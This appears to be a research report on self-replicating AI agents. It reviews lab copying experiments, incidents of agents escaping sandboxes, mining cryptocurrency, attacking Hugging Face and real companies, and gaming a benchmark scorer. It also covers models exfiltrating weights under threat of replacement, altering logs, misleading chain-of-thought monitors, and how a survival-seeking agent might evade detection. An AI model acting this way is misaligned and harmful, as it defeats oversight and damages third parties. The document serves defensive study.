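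- **Learning from earlier attempts.** When agents left notes for their successors, the success rate at setup rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.
- **Doing everything in sequence.** On a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, an agent had to find each machine, copy itself there, set up a model and continue.

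Models with up to 30 billion weights managed many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the sequence. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news article, reports that it reached seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 did not quite copy itself, because the model it installed was a different one, with 8 billion weights, as 量子位 also reports. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small for it. If somebody had switched off that server, the small models would have stayed on the devices, but nothing could have directed the next round. The machines also required no login, so the agent did not have to break in. Zhou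 and Freeman accept that this makes their result an upper limit on what would happen outside the laboratory.

In a post that Nolan quotes, Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux project, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents and told them to spread. The criticism is fair to this experiment, which tested neither hacking nor an agent's own initiative. But the Palisade and Toronto experiments did make agents break into machines, which weakens any argument that agents can't hack.

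Palisade tested Qwen3.6-27B in an easier environment than Anthropic used, which could explain why its result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that models of this size fail at the whole sequence. Palisade's agent had one known target at a time, on a server with a powerful GPU, and it could hand the installation to a second agent with a fresh memory. Anthropic's agents had to get through a network of small, unfamiliar devices.

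#### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, which they call a rough estimate. They also expect a population of such agents to double over a period of days and to be hard to shut down, because it would have no central server. The doubling time is a prediction rather than a measurement, since going from one machine to eight takes only three doublings.

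The hardware may be a tighter limit than the forecast suggests. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tested a model with 1 billion weights on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model passed six of eight simple checks, but it tried to switch on a light that was not on its list. A version four times as large would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. The test covered only six prompts in one evening, but a single device of this kind seems unlikely to run a model that could plan a break-in. Several devices can share a larger model, as the TV boxes did, but those boxes were on one local network, and boxes in different homes would have slower connections.

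Even a huge number of household devices would provide little computing power. 量子位 reports the Anthropic researchers' estimate that two million infected devices would match about 40 Nvidia H100s, the GPUs that many data centers use for AI. A thief could get the same power from five cloud machines with eight such GPUs each, if a stolen account's quota allowed it. An agent that needs fast computation therefore still has a reason to target cloud accounts, while one that mainly needs to be hard to remove might use household devices instead.

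Larger open-weight models have continued to improve. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, rated GLM-5.2's hacking abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's tests. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was available by September 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They published this through Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but they note that CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 highly for its hacking abilities.

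### What the tests leave out

An agent outside a laboratory would have to do several things that the researchers did for it.

| Task | Palisade | Toronto | Anthropic, eight-machine test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a machine | The researchers named the target | The worm searched a network of 33 | The agent searched a network of eight |
| Get in | One easy, planted weakness on each machine | At least one planted weakness on each machine | No login required |
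| Start a model there | Part of every successful run | Tested separately | A smaller model than the one in charge |
| Pay for the hardware | The researchers paid | The researchers paid | The researchers paid |

On a real network, most machines would have no weakness the agent could use, and it would waste time on those. Air and colleagues also admit that real websites rarely store a machine's login details where their agents found them. They think the main obstacle for a heavy copy would be finding vulnerable servers that have a suitable GPU and are reachable from the internet, but they did not test that search.

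An agent with a stolen cloud credential could order a GPU machine instead of searching for one, but it would face quotas, automatic restrictions on leaked keys and a bill that the owner might read. It would also have to keep the account or find another before the owner closed it. The experiments don't show how well agents handle any of this. They mostly test whether an agent can install a copy of itself on a new machine, with little testing of whether it can obtain resources or persist, which RepliBench also treats as parts of replication.

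Nobody tried to remove the copies, either. The Toronto network kept ordinary logs, but it had no antivirus software, active firewall or staff who might respond. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving copies could share the remaining GPUs and infect cleaned machines again, but the tests had no defender, so they could not measure how well this would work. The seven days of each run also don't show how long a copy would survive against a defender, because a copy that nobody is looking for can last as long as its machine stays on.

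Some omissions make the results too low. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or tune the scaffolding to the open-weight models, and newer models have since surpassed the ones they tested. Guan and colleagues used a model from 2025. The experiments also left out concealment, which a determined criminal would have no reason to omit. No experiment here combined these advantages with real defenses, so it is hard to say whether the advantages would outweigh the defenses.

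### Ability without a wish to spread

In all three experiments, the researchers told the agent to copy itself. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore measures its ability to do so and isn't evidence that it tends to copy itself unasked.

The evidence on tendency is thinner and depends heavily on the situation. Britain's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, according to Air and colleagues, even as success on its replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. They also cite three studies in which models did try:

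- Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of machines and put them under pressure to keep a service running. More than half of the models attempted to replicate.
- Meinke and colleagues (2024) told models that they would be replaced, and some of the models tried to copy their weights to another server.
- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents about a plan to make it comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in a comparison group.

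The comparison group suggests that most of the attempts in the last study came from the special training rather than a constant drive to escape. Air and colleagues think that current systems may lack any lasting motive to replicate. They worry, based more on theory than on experiments, that this could change as companies train agents for longer tasks, because an agent that stays running and has more resources is more likely to finish.

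A model may also copy itself to achieve some other goal. The Toronto worm rewrote its code and Palisade's agents downloaded weights from a public site because each step helped with the assigned task. An agent told to keep a service online no matter what might start extra copies of itself for the same reason, even if survival is not one of its goals. According to Live Science, a September 2025 study, apparently the one by Zhang and colleagues, argued that an agent's goals, independence and access to tools affect the danger more than its technical ability to start another copy.

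A criminal can prompt a model to copy itself, as the researchers did. Every model that completed Palisade's test is publicly available, and the smaller Qwen models run on a GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Like the mining worms, an AI worm with a human owner would therefore not need any tendency of its own to spread.

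## How long did it take to notice AI agents that left their limits?

In the cases with published dates, people took from about two days to more than six months to notice that an AI agent had got into systems it had no permission to use. In the largest attack, the victim noticed before the company running the agents did. Nobody has reported that any of these agents copied itself to another machine, so the cases are evidence only about detection.

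### An agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained ROME, a language model, to work as an agent. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. During training, the agent ran code in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from other systems.

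*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on the ROME agent, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred in several training runs with no obvious pattern. When they compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They also found in its logs that the agent had started the actions that set off the firewall.

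The agent had used some of its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer, which could have let someone bypass the firewall. It had not been instructed to do either, and its tasks didn't require them. The researchers regard both as side effects of training an agent to use tools by trial and error.

Of all the cases, this one is the closest to cryptojacking. The agent mined on hardware that somebody else was paying for, and a network alert exposed it, as one might expose a criminal's miner. *Let It Flow* gives no dates or durations, so we can't tell how long the agent mined before the first alert. It probably had more time because the team first suspected a human intruder or a faulty setting, and the violations continued while they investigated. The case got wider attention only in March 2026, about three months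 after the paper came out, when Axios covered it in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and into the AI model site Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Some of its 898 tasks may be impossible, and there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other as they looked for ways to cheat.

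OpenAI had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

#### Warnings before the attack

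The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could download software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes there. By May 26, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the notes and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

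On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and on July 4 their heavy use crashed it.

That led to a proper investigation, and on July 5 responders found an unauthorized user account and other changes the agents had made. They took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version early the next morning. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

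Fixing the first flaw was not enough, because the agents could look for another. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know at the time about the agents' message board or what it meant. People in at least two parts of the company had seen it by then, so the failure was partly due to poor communication.

#### From the break-in to the alert

On July 9, the agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left accessible without a login, and used it as a base. The next day, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11, a Saturday. Over that weekend, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and by July 13 they had downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator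 access to several clusters less than 13 hours after first running code on the company's systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday, July 13, the dwell time was about 43 to 58 hours. The alarm came from an automated system that uses language models to sort security signals and connect related ones.

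Hugging Face could have noticed the intrusion sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that several of the company's own tools had produced warnings, but these weren't given high enough priority, and nobody connected them while the attack was spreading. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

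Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on July 27. Extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* show why the warnings were hard to connect. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, and the few that worked were scattered among the failures. The agents also did little visible damage, and there were no deleted machines for Hugging Face to notice. In Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), Adrien Carreira, one of the investigators, said that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud in a mode that only simulates it.

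When Hugging Face made the attack public, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, eleven and a half days after the agents regained access to the internet. A security tool had flagged unusual requests inside OpenAI's own network, rather than activity at Hugging Face. Agents in later test runs were taking over machines in that network, and some had found a signing key, left behind by the July 13 agents, that let them create new administrator credentials.

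On July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, that was how OpenAI realized the two companies were investigating the same incident.

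#### After the alert

OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37 on July 19, five and a half hours after the alert. By 14:43, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had produced the alert. They gained full control of the underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, they solved one of the tasks OpenAI had assigned.

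Responders contained the agents within hours, but full cleanup took ten days, even though OpenAI controlled the models and the machines they ran on. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used this family of research models, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version, which had little traffic.

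Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had left pieces of code from their tests across its systems, and defenders struggled to tell these from real attack tools, so they rebuilt any system they had doubts about.

The agents did not copy themselves in either the light or the heavy sense. There were many because OpenAI had started many test runs. On Hugging Face's servers, they left small programs that fetched commands every few seconds and sent back the results. noze describes a "self-respawning fleet" of these on eleven machines. The programs could restart themselves, but the agents commanding them still ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have cut off the commands at any time by stopping its tests.

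#### How much outsiders have checked

METR and Redwood Research, another organization that studies risks from AI, investigated the agents' behavior separately. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce answers without solving the tasks. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because it might reject answers they had got by cheating.

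Almost all of the investigation's data came from July 7 to 13, and the agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Greenblatt, who is at Redwood, says the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. METR and Redwood also did not check OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before it came out.

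The warnings in May, on June 27 and on July 5, and the alert of July 19, all fall outside those seven days. OpenAI is therefore the main source for the dates and times of its own detection and response. Hugging Face's records support the dates of the attack, though OpenAI contributed to that timeline as well. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, and its account is unflattering enough that it is probably accurate on the main points. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate based on OpenAI's own report.

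### Four incidents in Anthropic's stored transcripts

Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems, which it disclosed on July 30, 2026. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth case, from January, which had gone unnoticed for between six and eight months.

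All four happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. The instructions gave Claude a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The cases differ in how the models behaved:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
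- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to third parties, then stopped when it realized that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. This is the January case.

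In each run, a single copy of Claude actively worked for 10 to 34 hours. Nobody at Anthropic stepped in because nobody knew what was happening. The research model stopped by itself, but Anthropic thinks that may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript.

After the fourth discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the earlier search provided, but it would still miss a case with none of the signs used in the first pass. Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR with a wider scope than the one at OpenAI. METR may examine transcripts from outside the incident dates and interview staff,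 who are allowed to share confidential information.

### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Start | First signal | Who noticed | Time to containment | Did the agent copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME at Alibaba | During training in 2025 | Firewall alerts about mining and network probing | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then the research team | No dates given | No. It mined on its training machines and connected to an outside computer |
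| OpenAI's agents, inside OpenAI | May 26, 2026, when they first reached the internet through Artifactory | Staff saw some of the activity around May 26, and a tool raised an alert on June 27 | OpenAI's staff and security tools | 54 days from the start, or 5.5 hours from the July 19 alert | No. They took over machines and accounts |
| OpenAI's agents, inside Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | Related security warnings, probably on July 13 | Hugging Face | About 2.5 days | No. They left small remote-controlled programs |
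| Three Anthropic incidents | Security tests before July 30, 2026 | A search of stored transcripts | Anthropic | Nobody intervened, and the runs ended by themselves | No. They used outside systems |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January 2026 | Transcripts that the first search had missed | Anthropic, in August | Nobody intervened, and the run ended by itself | No. It used outside systems |

OpenAI shut down the tests 54 days after the first escape through Artifactory. That period covers several groups of agents and a partial cleanup in early July, so it doesn't measure how long one agent survived.

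### Intrusions that people ran with AI agents

Criminals have used AI agents to break into companies. These cases show how fast an attack can go, and a person had some part in all of them.

Sysdig reported the AWS takeover that an attacker completed with AI help in less than eight minutes. In a second case, on May 10, 2026, Sysdig saw an attacker get in through a publicly reachable programming notebook, a web page where people write and run code. The attacker took two cloud credentials from that machine, used them to obtain a login key for another machine, and copied out a database in less than an hour. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* quotes Sysdig's description of everything after the initial break-in as "AI-agent-led". The September 2026 case that Adlam describes lasted just under ten hours, and a person directed the agents.

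Humans seem to have been least involved in the May case, but it is hard to be sure, because investigators see the requests that reach a victim's systems but rarely the instructions a person typed. Transcripts do exist for the Hugging Face attack, and no human directed its individual steps.

These durations run from the attacker's entry to the attacker's goal. They are not dwell times, since a victim could take days to notice an eight-minute attack, but they show how little time a defender has to stop one. If OpenAI's five and a half hours between alert and shutdown were typical, both Sysdig attacks would be over before the shutdown. If an alert reached a responder within minutes, as Hugging Face now intends, the responder might interrupt the May attack but could easily be too late for the eight-minute one.

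### How the times compare with ordinary cloud crime

The dwell times are within the range for human intruders. Mandiant's median for targeted attacks in 2025 was 14 days. Hugging Face noticed much sooner, OpenAI took eleven and a half days in July, and Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for longer than the 122-day median for espionage. Five cases are too few for a meaningful median, but nothing in them suggests that the agents were unusually hard or easy to notice.

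But an agent can do a lot in an ordinary dwell time. Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions spanning about 108 hours, an average of about 163 an hour. At that rate, an agent that went undetected for Mandiant's 14 days would take about 55,000 actions.

Automated attacks were already fast before AI agents carried them out. The scripts in the EleKtra-Leak mining campaign sent requests at about 20 times the average rate of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But those scripts had a fixed job, whereas the agents chose each step based on what had just happened and returned to earlier leads when a path failed. Hugging Face says a capable human could have found the same weaknesses. The agents tried far more of them than a person would have had the patience to try.

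The signals were mostly familiar ones, such as strange network traffic, unusual requests from an account and a service that stopped working. Many illicit cryptocurrency miners are discovered through the victim's cloud bill, but none of these agents were, because each developer was already paying for its agents' computing power and the agents didn't need to order more.

People also took longer to respond than AWS did in Unit 42's test, where it automatically restricted a leaked key within two minutes. At OpenAI, someone had to work out what was happening and decide whether to stop a test, and on June 27 they let it run.

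That decision is easier to understand because the agents were supposed to attack things. Scanning and break-in attempts were normal in the test, so responders had to judge which targets were out of bounds. A thief with a valid cloud key can be hard to spot for a similar reason.

### Did the developers' logs make detection easier?

A developer that runs its own agents can keep records no outsider would have, including every action and, for most models, the chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before it acts). It can also stop every agent at once. One would expect developers to catch misbehaving agents much sooner than a cloud provider or a hacked company could.

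Nobody was reading the agents' logs closely enough at the time to catch the incidents. At Alibaba and OpenAI, ordinary security tools raised the first alarms, and the logs helped explain them afterwards. Anthropic discovered its incidents only when it went back and searched the logs. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems six days before OpenAI's alert, even though it had no access to the agents' transcripts at OpenAI.

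The logs were most useful for identifying who or what was responsible. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was attacking but not which model it was or who was running it. Its investigators could reconstruct the attack in detail partly because they retrieved some of the agents' logs from the hijacked program on Modal while fighting the intrusion. Without those logs and OpenAI's own investigation, the source might still be unknown.

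Both companies have since tested whether automatic monitors would have caught their agents. OpenAI found that a reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, and the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. These tests used known cases, so they probably overstate how well the monitors would detect new kinds of behavior. Still, they suggest that better detection was possible and that the companies were not applying it to their internal tests.

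A monitor that reads everything can still be misled. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the chain of thought, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's analysts had made much the same mistake in July, when they took the models' stated beliefs largely at face value. They later concluded that the models had been discounting strong evidence that the systems were real. Some of OpenAI's agents also tried to conceal or alter records of their actions, though OpenAI says this did not affect the logs its monitors use. Anthropic found no such attempts in its four cases.

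Outside a developer's systems, how much of this would be available depends on where the model runs. If an agent used a hosted model, the company hosting it would have the transcripts, even if nobody looked at them. If it ran an open-weight model on hijacked machines, as the agents in the laboratory copying tests did, no company would have them. Defenders would have only their own security signals, as Hugging Face did. Hugging Face did well with those signals, but it is an AI company that already had language models sorting its alerts, and most victims of cloud crime have nothing like that.

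Noticing an agent also helps only if the agent can't survive the investigation that follows. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. However, they could not make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

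OpenAI's experience in July mostly fits that conclusion. The agents continued for weeks while nobody seriously tried to stop the tests, but the shutdown began on the same day as the alert that OpenAI finally acted on. The signing key left in Artifactory is the worrying exception. Six days after the original theft, agents based on a different model found the key and used it to regain administrator access, which didn't require any agent from the first group to still be running.

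## Would a self-copying AI agent be easier or harder to find than a cryptominer?

An AI agent that carried its own model would probably be easier to notice than a cryptominer while moving to a new machine, because it would have to transfer a very large file and find a GPU. Once running, it might be harder to recognize, since much of its activity could pass for ordinary software work. An agent that called a hosted model instead would give the machine's owner less to notice, but the company hosting the model would receive every request and could cut the agent off. These judgments are based on past cryptomining cases, laboratory tests and a few incidents involving agents that did not copy themselves.

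### Six signs a defender might see

| Sign | Cryptominer | Self-copying agent | Effect on finding the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known network destinations | Mining pools | None that only agents use | Harder | Good for miners, inferred for agents |
| Size of the files moved | Small | About 50 kilobytes (light) or over 100 gigabytes (heavy) | Easier for heavy copies only | Good on size, none on whether defenders would notice |
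| Need for GPUs | Optional | Needed by heavy copies for useful speed | Easier for heavy copies only | Good |
| Cost to the victim | Low per miner, high for a large operation | Higher per heavy copy | Depends on the number of copies | Fair |
| Resemblance to legitimate work | Low, since a miner repeats one calculation | Often high | Harder where people already use AI | Weak |
| Adapting after a removal | Usually the same methods again | May find a new way in | Harder | Fair |

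Miners usually work through a mining pool, and defenders keep useful but incomplete lists of the pools' addresses. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) describes how TeamTNT passed its miners' traffic through its own server so that infected machines didn't contact a known pool. An agent has no equivalent of a pool. A heavy copy could work without contacting any fixed address, and a light copy would contact the same AI company as many legitimate programs. That traffic would stand out only in an organization that doesn't use the company's models.

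File size helps the defender more. Moving the 119-gigabyte model from Palisade's tests over a one-gigabit connection takes at least 16 minutes, and anyone measuring the network's traffic could see it. But companies also move large backups, and AI developers download model weights from public sites every day, so an agent's transfer may not stand out. None of the copying experiments tested whether a defender would distinguish the transfer from ordinary traffic.

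A heavy copy's need for GPUs narrows the search for it. A Monero miner doesn't need a GPU, so it can run on almost any machine it reaches. Far fewer machines can run a heavy copy, and the number falls as its model grows. A model that filled 10 terabytes would need at least 125 Nvidia H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and few stolen accounts would have the quota for that. An unexpected order for GPUs would give an account's owner good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that an agent was responsible, because the miners in AWS's late-2025 case ordered them too.

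A GPU for one of the smaller Qwen models rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so one heavy copy of the agent would add about $720 to $1,440 to a month's bill. The miner that Fuentes and colleagues tested added $110. One heavy copy therefore costs more than one miner, but miners rarely run alone, and the six-figure bills that Microsoft saw came from large numbers of machines. A company with a large cloud bill could overlook one heavy copy as easily as one miner.

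The evidence on whether an agent would resemble legitimate work is the weakest. A miner repeats one kind of calculation, and researchers have trained software to recognize the pattern. An agent writes code, runs commands and calls models, as programmers and their own AI tools do. OpsMatters' *What Is LLMjacking?* (2026) states that stolen AI use can be harder to detect because it blends into normal traffic, but this claim comes from a video description and has no data to support it. An agent looks much less ordinary when it tries to spread. In the Toronto experiment, more than half of the worm's attempts to take over a machine failed, and on a monitored network each failure could set off an alert. A miner that stays on one machine makes no such attempts, though a mining worm does.

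Agents have a clearer advantage over cryptominers after a removal. Mining groups seldom changed their tools, while OpenAI's test agents found a new way onto the internet within two days of the July cleanup. But OpenAI had restarted the tests itself, whereas an agent in stolen accounts could try again only if a copy survived or somebody launched a new one.

### Why miners accept losses, and whether an agent would

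Mining cryptocurrency in the cloud costs far more than it earns. Sysdig (2022) estimated that TeamTNT ran up $430,000 in cloud bills to earn $8,100 in cryptocurrency, or about $53 for every $1. Sysdig based this estimate on ten of the group's wallets, which had received about 40 coins of Monero, and on tests of many kinds of AWS machine. In those tests, mining one coin, worth about $200 at the time, cost a median of $11,000.

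The ratio is only a rough guide. If the price of Monero doubled, the ratio would halve. The estimate also assumes all the mining was billed at AWS's hourly rates. But TeamTNT often broke into machines already running, whose owners may have paid little extra. Sysdig probably missed some wallets too, so the total damage may be larger, but that wouldn't change the ratio.

The hourly rent, *p*, would be about 53 times the hourly earnings, *r*, in the formula for mining profits at the start. A miner who paid the rent would lose 98 cents of every dollar spent. Thieves can ignore the rent because the victim pays it and because access is cheap to replace, as PurpleUrchin's free accounts were.

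An AI agent could ignore the victim's costs in the same way, except where a large bill would draw attention. But losing its machines would matter more to an agent than to a miner. If a thief could run either 100 machines for one day before the owner shut them all down, or two machines for 30 days, the first plan would yield 100 machine-days and the second 60. A miner keeps the coins either way, so it should choose the first. An agent that wanted to keep running would choose the second, because the first would leave it with nowhere to run after a day.

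An agent that values its own survival should therefore take more care than a miner to avoid detection, at least while it has few copies. Once it had copies in many unrelated accounts, losing some would matter less, and it might take the same risks as a miner. An agent that doesn't value its survival might be careless from the start, for example if a criminal had told it to copy itself as fast as possible. The evidence that current agents value their survival is thin, so defenders can't assume they would be cautious.

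### LLMjacking, the closest existing crime

In LLMjacking, a thief uses a hosted AI model through someone else's account, and the account's owner pays for every request. Sysdig coined the term in May 2024 after watching thieves take cloud credentials from a web server with a known flaw and use them to try to reach Anthropic's Claude models. Sysdig also found the thieves' script for testing credentials on ten AI services. Other evidence suggested they used a program that lets many people share a pool of accounts without seeing the credentials, so Sysdig concluded that the thieves probably meant to sell access.

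Sysdig calculated that such a theft could, at worst, cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. AWS's quota for Claude 2 allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, or $8 a minute per region. A thief who used the full quota in four regions all day would run up a bill of $46,080.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the worst-case loss to over $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. According to MSSP Alert, one victim's bill grew even faster for a short time, reaching $30,000 after three hours.

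The thieves used the models in bursts. Sysdig saw a few hundred requests on most days, but 61,000 in three hours on July 11, 2024. About 95% of the prompts it analyzed were for role-play, often sexual. A student in Russia, where sanctions limit access to American AI services, asked for help with a university project. Some thieves switched on models that the victim had never used, and some turned off the detailed record of prompts, but AWS's main log still recorded which models they had called.

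#### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued a group that sold access to AI services, including its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the network, which the company calls Storm-2139. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and sold them, and users generated forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities. The group got in with customers' credentials it had collected from public sources.

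Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website the group depended on. After the court unsealed the case in January, some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators.

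Microsoft is the only source for how well this worked, and it conceded that "no disruption is complete in one day." The seizure would probably also work against agents if all their copies reached their models through one website. The threat of a lawsuit wouldn't work unless a person was running the agents.

#### The cases of 2026

LLMjacking has since become an organized trade. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* covers Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which Pillar Security found between December 2025 and January 2026. The operation searched for poorly protected AI systems, tested them and sold access. Decoy AI servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions from it, an average of 972 a day. Because these attacks were on decoys, they indicate how hard criminals are looking for targets, but can't be used to count real victims.

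In October, the security company Bitsight reported that an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums runs on stolen AI keys (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). The tool is close to a light copy, because it is an agent that attacks other systems while a stranger pays for its model. But people buy and start the tool, so it isn't autonomous replication.

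Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a November report on incidents its Mandiant business handled, describes the largest losses. Some victims ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and the total at some organizations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the thieves' access, according to Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026). At $100,000 a day, a bill takes ten days to reach $1 million, so some victims may have been slow to react to a very obvious sign.

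*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) gives more details from the same report. In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. In another, a reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim with almost $1 million in costs. The reseller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much, so LLMjackers, like miners, may earn far less than their victims lose. Several victims had never activated the AI services that appeared on their bills. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorized activation as a critical incident, and such an activation would expose a light copy just as well as a thief.

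Google contrasts these sudden charges with cryptojacking, which it describes as gradual. SiliconANGLE (2022) partly supports this, reporting that miners could work slowly enough for victims to notice only when the bill came. But the same article mentions mining bills of up to $500,000, and the late-2025 miners used whole quotas at once, so in both crimes the thief chooses how fast to spend.

A single copy that used its model lightly would also be much less conspicuous than the LLMjackers in Google's report. An agent that called its model every ten seconds would make 360 requests an hour. The thieves who made 500,000 requests in eight hours made about as many as 170 such agents would. The recorded cases therefore show how victims notice a busy resale business, and they may be a poor guide to whether anyone would notice one careful agent.

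Google expects criminals to favor LLMjacking over cryptojacking, and Sysdig has called it "the new cryptomining." According to Muncaster, Google also found that LLMjackers make money by ordering GPU machines on victims' accounts. A self-copying agent that needs a lot of computing power would need GPU machines too, so monitoring for LLMjacking could also help expose such agents.

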